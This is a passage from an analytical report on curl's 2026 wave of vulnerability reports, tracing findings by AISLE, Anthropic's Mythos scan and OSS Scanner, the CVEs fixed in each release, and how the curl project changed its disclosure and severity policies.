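By 12 June there were 18 confirmed vulnerabilities. In that day's email, *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg projected more than 70 for the whole year and noted that the first half would bring more than 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Curl 8.21.0, released on 24 June, fixed all 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low. That was a record for a single release and brought the total since 1998 to 206. SecurityWeek noted that there were no public reports of successful attacks on users through any curl flaw.

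The release also contained the oldest vulnerability anyone had yet reported in curl. curl's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) concerns mutual TLS, in which the client, as well as the server, proves its identity with a certificate and a private key. If a program connects to a server for one customer, then changes the certificate settings and starts a transfer for another, the second transfer needs a new connection because the server ties the identity to the connection. But libcurl ignored some of these settings, in particular those for the private key, when checking whether it could reuse a connection. It could therefore reuse the old one, and the server would treat the second customer as the first.

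The mistake had been in libcurl since version 7.7, released in March 2001. It resembles CVE-2022-27782, whose fix added several forgotten settings to the same comparison but evidently not these. It does not affect the command-line tool. The curl project rated the flaw low severity, and Debian's *CVE-2026-8932* calls it a minor issue. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8932* calls it important, the same rating Red Hat gave the flaw that Mythos found.

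Three of the 18 are memory-safety flaws. curl's *CVE-2026-8925* (2026), graded medium, describes a double-free in the code for logging in to mail servers. In simplified form, curl did this:

```c
free(login);
/* other code runs here */
free(login);
```

The first line releases memory, but the variable `login` still contains its address. By the time the last line runs, the program may have put something else at that address, in which case the line releases memory that is still in use. Programmers usually prevent this by emptying the variable after the first release, because `free` does nothing when it gets an empty address, but curl's code omitted this step. A mail server can partly influence the order and timing of events, so the team could not rule out an attack, although it thought an attacker would find it hard to control which memory was affected. The flaw exists only in copies of curl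 built with libgsasl, an optional login library.

curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) covers a use-after-free in a feature of HTTP/2, a version of HTTP that can run several transfers over one connection. A program could tell the server that one transfer depended on another. libcurl stores the settings and state of a transfer in an object called a handle. If a program set up such a dependency, reset the handle and then deleted it, libcurl tried to change a structure that the reset had already released. A sanitizer, like those in the Mythos scan, reports the error when a program makes these calls in this order, but somebody has to think of the order first. Hardly any program uses the feature, so the team graded the flaw low and fixed it by removing the feature.

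In the three other medium flaws, login details go to the wrong server because a program uses one handle for several transfers. In curl's *CVE-2026-9079* (2026), a program tells libcurl to forget a proxy's password, but libcurl keeps it and uses it again. The other two concern Digest, a login method in which the client sends a value calculated from the password instead of the password itself. curl's *CVE-2026-8927* (2026) describes how libcurl could send one proxy's value to a different proxy, which could then pose as the client. curl's *CVE-2026-11856* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake with ordinary servers. A hostile server could use the value only to repeat one particular request, and the data it received would not show which server the value was for.

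### Who found them

AISLE claimed six of the 18. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, quotes the company as saying that the next-best AI-powered organisation had three, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each.

curl's credits confirm the six. The advisories for the 25-year-old flaw, the double-free and the HTTP/2 flaw all name Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research, apparently the same Rogers who had sent curl the ZeroPath lists in 2025. So do curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), about passwords stored in a `.netrc` file, curl's *CVE-2026-9080* (2026), about another use-after-free, and curl's *CVE-2026-9547* (2026), about SSH server keys. Rogers reported all six between 13 and 20 May, and they include all three memory-safety flaws.

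The finders of six others were

- four members of a team at Xuanwu Lab, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent (the proxy password that libcurl kept),
- Ady Elouej (Digest login to proxies),
- the HackerOne user jjchuck (Digest login to ordinary servers),
- Muhamad Arga Reksapati, in curl's *CVE-2026-8458* (2026) (reuse of a connection that had logged in to a different service),
- the HackerOne user vegagent (curl's "super cookie" flaw), and
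- the HackerOne user renjian, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9546* (2026) (a web address that curl went on sending after the program had cleared it).

Unlike the credit for the Mythos finding, which includes the words "powered by Mythos", none of these credits names a model. AISLE's figure of one each for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is a minimum, because any of the other finders may have used Claude or GPT without saying so.

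AISLE's six CVEs don't establish its claim that its system can outperform frontier models "at a fraction of the cost". AISLE had been searching curl since September 2025, and the man who reported the six already knew the code well, whereas the Mythos scan was a single session. The price of either search is unknown. But AISLE's result does weaken one defence of Mythos, that earlier tools had left it little to find, because AISLE was one of those tools and still found six vulnerabilities within two weeks of the scan.

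Some press accounts misdescribed the other finds. Paganini wrote that AISLE and others had found 18 issues besides the one from Mythos, but the 18 include that one. SecurityWeek wrote that a community effort after the Mythos finding had uncovered the flaws. There is no sign of an organised effort, and Reksapati's report arrived on 8 May, before the scan became public.

The closest comparison with the Mythos scan is a review by a security engineer at the firm Trail of Bits, who spent a week on curl's code in early June and listed 22 issues. Stenberg described the work as part of some kind of cooperation with OpenAI and presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models. By 12 June the curl team had confirmed one of the issues as a vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. AISLE counted one vulnerability for OpenAI's models, which is probably this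 one.

Mythos had produced a similar list a month earlier, with about 25 entries and one confirmed vulnerability. A professional engineer working for a week, presumably with a rival company's models, did about as well. That supports Stenberg's view that Mythos had no large advantage on curl. Flaws were slightly harder to find in the code the engineer searched, because the team had been fixing some of them throughout May.

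### How much the scan of 6 May missed

According to curl's list for version 8.20.0, all 18 vulnerabilities were already in that release, which came out a week before the scan. Eleven of the reports arrived between 8 May and 10 June, and the CVE numbers of the remaining six are from the same period or later. The commit Mythos scanned almost certainly contained all 18, because if a developer had accidentally removed one of the flaws between 29 April and 6 May, its reporter would have been describing code that no longer existed.

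Mythos identified one of them:

1 / 18 ≈ 5.6%

None of the other 17 vulnerabilities matches any of Mythos's four rejected claims. Some of the 17 also involve SSH, but they concern different mistakes. The ordinary bugs described earlier, such as the number range and the crash on a long configuration file, are also unrelated to the 17. Even if one of the log's minor remarks touched the code behind one of the 17, Mythos did not identify the flaw as a vulnerability. The suspicion about connection reuse that Mythos held back cannot count as a find either.

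At least seven of the 17 belong to kinds of flaw that Mythos had set out to look for.

| What Mythos searched for | What it missed |
|---|---|
| Connections reused for the wrong transfer | Client-certificate settings left out of the comparison (CVE-2026-8932); login to a different service (CVE-2026-8458) |
| Use-after-free and double-free | Mail login (CVE-2026-8925); pausing a transfer at the wrong moment (CVE-2026-9080); HTTP/2 dependencies (CVE-2026-10536) |
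| Host names compared wrongly, including trailing dots | "Super cookies" (CVE-2026-8924) |
| Mistakes with `.netrc` | Use of another user's password (CVE-2026-8926) |

The two connection flaws are the most surprising misses. A complete version of its last-phase check on connection settings should have caught both.

The Digest flaws are almost as surprising, because both resemble CVE-2026-7168, which the curl project fixed in April and which was on the list that Mythos used to search for variants. The project describes the proxy flaw as "almost identical" to the April one. Mythos looked for login details that leak when a server redirects curl elsewhere, whereas the Digest flaws leak them when the program itself moves on to another server or proxy. These cases suggest that the scan's thoroughness was at least as much of a problem as its choice of where to look.

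The figure of 5.6% is an upper bound because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the scanned code contained. In June the total was at least 18, of which Mythos had found one, and each further discovery lowers that share. On 2 September the project published nine more. curl's list shows that all nine entered the code before 8.20.0 and were still there in 8.21.0, so they must have been there on 6 May. That raised the total to at least 27 and lowered the share to 3.7%. By mid-November curl's vulnerability table showed 46 known flaws in version 8.20.0, which lowers the share to about 2.2%, provided that none of the latest ones matches something in the Mythos report.

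The bound is rough because it depends on what the curl team counts as a vulnerability. If the team had accepted the two SSH claims, Mythos would have found 3 of 20 by June, or 15%. One finding is also very little to calculate from. One more would have doubled the share, and a second run might have produced different findings.

The 18 flaws are the ones that remained after earlier searches, so 5.6% is not the share of flaws that Mythos would find in code nobody had searched before.

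By the same measure, AISLE found a third of the 18, and the Trail of Bits engineer found one, as Mythos did. No single search came close to finding them all. The measure is a little unfair to later searchers, because normally only the first person to report a flaw gets the credit, and AISLE may have found some that others had already reported. Mythos's report reached curl before those for any of the other flaws whose dates are known, so Mythos would have been credited with any of those it had found.

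### The July pause and the quieter August

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July, a break it called the "summer of bliss", and postponed the next release by two weeks to make room for it. Stenberg feared an avalanche of reports when submissions reopened on Monday 3 August. The first arrived after 30 minutes, but only seven came in that week, as he reported in the August emails that follow *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026*. When he wrote, the team had confirmed one of the seven, a low-severity vulnerability.

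Seven reports in a week is not far below May's rate of more than one a day. At that rate, a month's backlog would have been over 30, so hardly anyone seems to have saved up reports during the break. The following week the team confirmed no new vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote that reports were still rather infrequent. One was AI slop from a researcher whom the AI seemed to have badly misled, and the team banned the sender.

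The lull does not necessarily mean that flaws were scarce, since bug hunters take holidays and some may have turned to other projects while curl was closed. It did not last long. On 14 August the team had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, and the release of 2 September fixed nine, one of medium severity and eight low.

Stenberg was convinced that the flood would end eventually, but he did not know whether that would take six months or four years. In *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, he proposed that a serious fall in the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities could be a sign that the end is near. He had already suggested their age as a measure in April. The median had dropped with release 8.21.0 but was still over six years, and the average was over eight.

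Those figures appear to cover every vulnerability in curl's history, so 18 new ones can't change them much. The 18 alone look much younger, with a median age of under three years. Half first appeared in version 8.8.0, from May 2024, or later. Their average age was higher, at about seven years, because three were more than 20 years old.

The drop in median age did not last, as the nine vulnerabilities of 2 September had a median age of about six years. By Stenberg's test, the drop might have suggested that old flaws were running out, but new flaws in new code can also lower the median even if plenty of old ones remain.

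## Anthropic's scanner returns to curl, September to November 2026

On 15 September, thirteen days after that release, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that was worse than any of the nine. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, a then-unannounced Anthropic service that uses the company's AI models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The curl team confirmed the report within hours. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, could let a malicious server run its own code on a device that uploads a file to it. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

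### A use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads

An HTTP/2 connection can carry several transfers at once. Besides the handle for each transfer, libcurl has a larger object, called a multi handle, that manages all of them. As Stenberg (2026) explained in *A UAF turned RCE*, a server could break off an upload in such a way that libcurl ended the transfer correctly but kept the memory address of its handle. (The title's abbreviations stand for "use-after-free" and "remote code execution".)

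The program would then detect that the upload had failed, release the handle and shut down the multi handle. During the shutdown, libcurl could accept more data from the server and put it in the memory that the released handle had occupied, while still treating that memory as a handle. A handle contains the addresses of functions that libcurl calls, so a server that replaced one of these addresses could control what code the device ran next. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make such attacks harder, but libcurl also sent the server data that revealed some of these addresses.

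The attack is more than a theory. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2, která umožňuje spustit kód* reports that the finder managed to run code on the uploading computer. The report to curl came with a packaged test environment that reproduces the problem, and Stenberg called both "awesome". Outside such an environment, an attacker would need a good deal of luck or knowledge:

- The victim has to upload something to the attacker's server, and the server's certificate has to pass curl's checks.
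- The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes.
- The attacker has to know what kind of processor the device has.
- The program has to reserve memory in a particular order and in particular sizes, which differ between Linux distributions, system libraries and applications.
- Two other libraries, nghttp2 and OpenSSL, have to behave in a particular way.
- The attacker has only about 23 bytes of memory to work with.

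The certificate is the weakest of these obstacles because anyone can get a valid one for a website they own, but it does rule out an attacker who only intercepts the connection. Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash and thinks a successful attack is unlikely, so the team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical.

The curl developers had been working on the underlying weakness for some years. They are replacing stored addresses inside libcurl with identification numbers, which libcurl looks up whenever it needs a transfer. If the transfer is gone, the lookup finds nothing, whereas an old address still leads to whatever is now in that memory. The lookups make curl slightly slower. Stenberg acknowledged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented the mistake.

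The team kept the flaw private and moved the next release two weeks earlier, to 14 October. Stenberg thought that releasing even sooner would risk new mistakes, and the six weeks since the previous release gave the team time to fix many other flaws. A week before the release, he announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl 8.23.0 would fix 22 vulnerabilities, but he gave no details of the one rated high severity.

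The day after the release, 窓の杜's *データ転送ライブラリ「curl」に特定の条件でリモートからコードを実行される脆弱性* (2026) reported 24 vulnerabilities. Two of the CVE numbers in CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026), a French government advisory, are much higher than the others, so the curl team probably added them in the last week before the release. Either figure exceeds June's record of 18.

AISLE claimed 18 of the vulnerabilities in the October release. On the same day, the curl project published an audit report from the company. AISLE had by then found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote in a post archived in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that no other group or individual had ever found as many. Anthropic's single finding was more severe than any of AISLE's 18, which supports Stenberg's doubts about comparing tools by counting bugs.

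### What the May scan missed

Root.cz and Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) both give the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. Version 8.12.0 came out in February 2025. The commit that Mythos scanned on 6 May 2026 dates from between 8.20.0 and 8.21.0, which are both affected, so it almost certainly contained the flaw.

Mythos missed this vulnerability, the most serious one known to have been in the code, even though the May log lists HTTP/2 among the areas the scan covered. Mythos had also looked for use-after-free errors in clean-up code that runs after something goes wrong, which is where this one occurs.

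As far as anyone knows, everyone else who searched curl in those 19 months also missed CVE-2026-92392. AISLE had studied the code for a year and had reported a different use-after-free in the HTTP/2 code in the spring. Missing the vulnerability therefore doesn't show that Mythos was worse than its rivals. The discovery does weaken the most flattering explanation for Mythos's short list of findings in May, that decades of testing had left nothing serious in curl to find.

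It also provides the first evidence from curl about exploitation, which the May scan didn't test. This time, Anthropic's side produced a working attack as well as a description of a flaw. It isn't public how much of the attack was a model's work and how much was Tong's, and an attack that works in a prepared environment is still far from one that works on strangers' devices.

The demonstration may also have affected the grade. In June the team had graded a double-free medium because it could not rule out an attack. For CVE-2026-92392, the demonstration had shown that an attack was possible. curl doesn't normally count a crash caused by a hostile server as a vulnerability, so a reporter who had seen only a crash, the usual outcome, might have had trouble convincing the team that the flaw was more than a bug.

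### Which model made the find

Nobody outside Anthropic can establish whether Mythos found in September what it had missed in May. Stenberg wrote in October only that the find "presumably" involved the company's AI models. A month later, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he wrote that he didn't think Anthropic had officially said which model the scanner used. Neither post mentions Mythos.

Anthropic had said when it announced the service on 8 October that the reports come from "our strongest models (including Claude Mythos)", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) also describes the scanner as using Mythos and other Claude models. A Russian report, *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), names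 Claude Opus 5.5 as one of the others. None of these sources links a particular model to a particular find.

The name "Mythos" had also come to cover several models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, describes Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview, the model used on curl in May. On 6 October, Anthropic (2026) listed Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models. The company keeps a public record of the flaws it reports. The contents of each entry, as listed in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), include the type of bug, the dates and up to three severity ratings, but not the model used.

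Even if a later Mythos did find the flaw, the reason could be a better model, a better harness or many more attempts. The find shows that Anthropic's tools and staff could discover a serious vulnerability in curl by September, but not whether the May model could have done so with the same support.

### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic modelled the service on OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service. The maintainers of an important open-source project apply through GitHub, and Anthropic considers each application individually. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), the maintainers supply a file describing the project and a test environment without internet access. Anthropic then scans the code at its own expense, emails a first batch of reports, and periodically rescans the code for new flaws and old ones it missed.

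OSS Scanner differs from Anthropic's earlier open-source scan mainly in that nobody checks the reports before they go out. In six months, the company's models had produced more than 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities, and people had checked only about 6,000. Some maintainers asked for all the reports without waiting for checks, and Anthropic sent them about 5,000. OSS Scanner makes that the normal procedure, which moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers, who have to check the reports themselves.

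Before the launch, Anthropic had professional testers assess 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting a flaw, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid. That is an excellent result, but we can infer little from it about low-severity findings, which made up nearly all of those curl received.

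Anthropic warned that reports could overstate severity or be wrong about what a project regards as a security problem. Maintainers can reduce that risk by specifying which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and how it should rate severity. The service is meant for teams that already keep up with confirmed serious reports and have time for more, according to Help Net Security, so curl was a doubtful candidate in October 2026.

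### Minor vulnerabilities go public

On 20 October Stenberg said that reports kept "pouring in" and that all the main maintainers felt overloaded. From 26 October, the team would ask people to report suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. Only high and critical flaws would still be reported privately through HackerOne. This leaves few reports private, because for several years the team has quickly judged more than 90% of reports to be below high severity.

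Each suspected vulnerability on GitHub gets a label showing that the team hasn't assessed it yet. Anyone can comment. The team then changes the label to "low" or "medium", or to "none" if it considers the problem just a bug. It will reconsider if someone makes a good argument. People can also watch the team draft the advisory. The official CVE entry, which security scanners and other projects rely on, still appears only on the day the fix is released.

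Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, conceded that this does not reduce the work per report, but he hoped to spread the work over more people, who could help judge a claim, write the advisory or find which version introduced a mistake. Operating system makers would learn of fixes sooner. He also wanted better fixes. He wrote that whenever curl announced new vulnerabilities, an "army of AI-using researchers" would search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes, and he wanted them to do that before a release rather than after.

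curl's record supports that last reason, because the STARTTLS flaw from the May scan and one of June's Digest flaws both closely resembled flaws fixed in April. More people looking at the April fixes in advance might have caught both.

Attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg called this unfortunate but unavoidable, and because of it he restricted the practice to lesser flaws. The team had already been publishing fixes for such flaws before each release, and a capable attacker could work out what a fix was for. But an attacker can now see the problem before there is a fix, often with a working demonstration attached. Users stay exposed until the next release, and those who depend on a device maker for updates stay exposed for longer.

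Some people also worried that a researcher might mistake a high-severity flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg replied that researchers practically never understate their findings. He is probably right about people who claim a vulnerability, but his reply is less reassuring about people who report an ordinary crash, which is what CVE-2026-92392 would usually have looked like.

In the policy on its website, the curl project now also asks reporters to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated text.

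### A higher bar for "low"

The team had discussed going further and no longer treating low-severity flaws as vulnerabilities. It decided against this because a reporter can appeal within the CVE system. Stenberg reasoned that if curl refused a CVE for a real vulnerability, somebody else would assign one.

Instead, the team is gradually raising the requirements for a low grade. Stenberg complained that AI models try endless combinations of libcurl's options until something unexpected happens. Many of these combinations would never occur in a real program, and others would fail every time, so a programmer would notice at once. He argued that a CVE for such a problem protects nobody and makes work for curl and everyone who has to respond to it.

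This is a reasonable way to use scarce time, and the public can now challenge the decisions. But it also gives an overworked team a second motive, besides the one Stenberg had already acknowledged, to keep the number of vulnerabilities down. It also makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, because a finding that counted as a low-severity vulnerability in May might count as just a bug in November.

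### The 45 claims of 5 November

Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, applied to join OSS Scanner at the end of October, and Anthropic soon accepted. The first results arrived early on 5 November in an automated email with a count of 45 security vulnerabilities in curl in the subject line. The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Stenberg had expected a long list like this from Mythos in April.

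Each of the 45 claims came with a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg put them on GitHub one by one over several days so that his colleagues wouldn't be shocked by getting them all at once. By 18 November the team had reached a first verdict on every claim. It accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. It considered 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs.

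Stenberg called the last of the 45 "completely wrong". The scanner proposed replacing correct code with an inferior version, and a project that applied the AI-written patch without reading it would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

Three rates follow from these verdicts:

- confirmed vulnerabilities: 5 / 45 ≈ 11%
- just bugs: 36 / 45 = 80%
- real problems of either kind: 41 / 45 ≈ 91%

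Earlier in the year, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received were bugs but not vulnerabilities. If 15–16% were vulnerabilities, as in April, then roughly two in five reports described no new problem. Four of the scanner's 45 reports, or about one in eleven, described no new problem. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability.

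The wolfSSL project had similar results. According to the Russian report on the launch, Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that only two of 74 reports were false and that five had led to CVEs. So 97% of the reports were real and 7% led to CVEs, close to curl's 91% and 11%. Two projects are a small sample, but the similar rates suggest that the scanner itself tends to produce mostly real reports and few CVEs, and that this is not just a result of curl's strict standards.

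### November's results beside May's

| | May (Mythos) | November (OSS Scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all low | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Just a bug | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| Neither | 3 (60%) | 4 (9%) |
| Ordinary bugs listed separately | About 20 | 23, not assessed by 18 November |
| Claimed vulnerabilities as a share of all findings | About 20% | 66% |

The fall from 20% to 11% isn't meaningful by itself, because the 95% confidence interval for five successes in 45, calculated the same way as May's, runs from about 4% to 24% and so includes May's rate. The higher bar also matters. If the team had accepted four more of the 36 bugs under its old standard, the November rate would have been 9 / 45, or 20%.

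The rise in real problems from 40% to 91% also overstates the improvement, because it covers only what each scan called a vulnerability. Nearly all of the 20 or so ordinary bugs in the May report were real too. The team recognised about 22 of all 25 findings in that report, or 88%, as real problems, so the two scans were about equally accurate on that measure.

The two scanners differed in how they sorted their findings. Mythos presented only a fifth of its May findings as vulnerabilities and correctly labelled the rest as minor, while OSS Scanner presented two thirds of its findings as vulnerabilities. The May scan had used curl's disclosure policy to separate vulnerabilities from minor findings, perhaps with a person's help. OSS Scanner accepts guidance about severity from each project, so better instructions might greatly reduce the number of minor findings it presents as vulnerabilities.

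However, the November scan found five vulnerabilities, compared with one in May, even though the team had fixed about 50 in between and had become stricter about what to accept. Some of the five may be in code that the developers wrote after May, and no one outside Anthropic knows how much computing the scan used, so the comparison can't show that the model had improved.

The reports also took up maintainers' time. If each took as long to handle as one did in 2025, 45 reports would take about 70 to 540 working hours. The supplied demonstrations probably saved some of that time, but the reports were as long and wordy as AI reports usually are. A few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but for most of the problems someone had to work through the report and write a fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved on 18 November, and nobody had yet looked at the separate list of 23.

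Stenberg doubted that all this effort did much for users. He noted that people normally report a bug because curl did something they didn't want, whereas an AI scanner tends to report problems no user has ever run into. He was glad of the fixes and noted that curl had asked for the scan. Without it, others with good tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. But he called the severity of the findings "trivial" and wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later scans were no better.

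That assessment concerns only the November list. A month earlier, the Russian report on the launch cited him as saying the scanner had helped find several problems, including one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years. If curl leaves the service, it could miss a rare serious finding among many minor ones.

### 81 vulnerabilities by mid-November

Many people still assumed that Stenberg was struggling with invented reports, and told him to ignore the "slop". In a post on 22 October, he repeated his April statement that such reports had practically disappeared. He had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the past few months, and AI had played some part in every one. Most were accurate, so he declined to call them slop. He wrote that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI had found it would betray curl's users and break his obligations to the customers who pay for support.

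He described the new problem as "high volume, high quality". The models were still bad at judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how severe it was, though he noted that human reporters have the same difficulty. They had become much better at proving that a flaw was real, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work and now took "a prompt or two".

By 17 November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about one every four days. That was already above the minimum of 70 that Stenberg had projected in June for the whole year, and the stricter standard used in the autumn will have kept the count down.

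Stenberg gave the total in a post about two recent attempts to rewrite curl in Rust. One cost $8,600, according to its makers. Their AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, during which the curl team made over 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked. Stenberg wrote that only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities were mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would most likely have prevented.

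The share of such mistakes was 17%, less than half the roughly 40% he had estimated for curl's vulnerabilities in general. Fuzzers and curl's own defences had been removing memory errors for years, and AI tools were now finding the logic errors that remained. But these percentages don't account for severity, and CVE-2026-92392, the year's only high-severity flaw so far, was a memory error.
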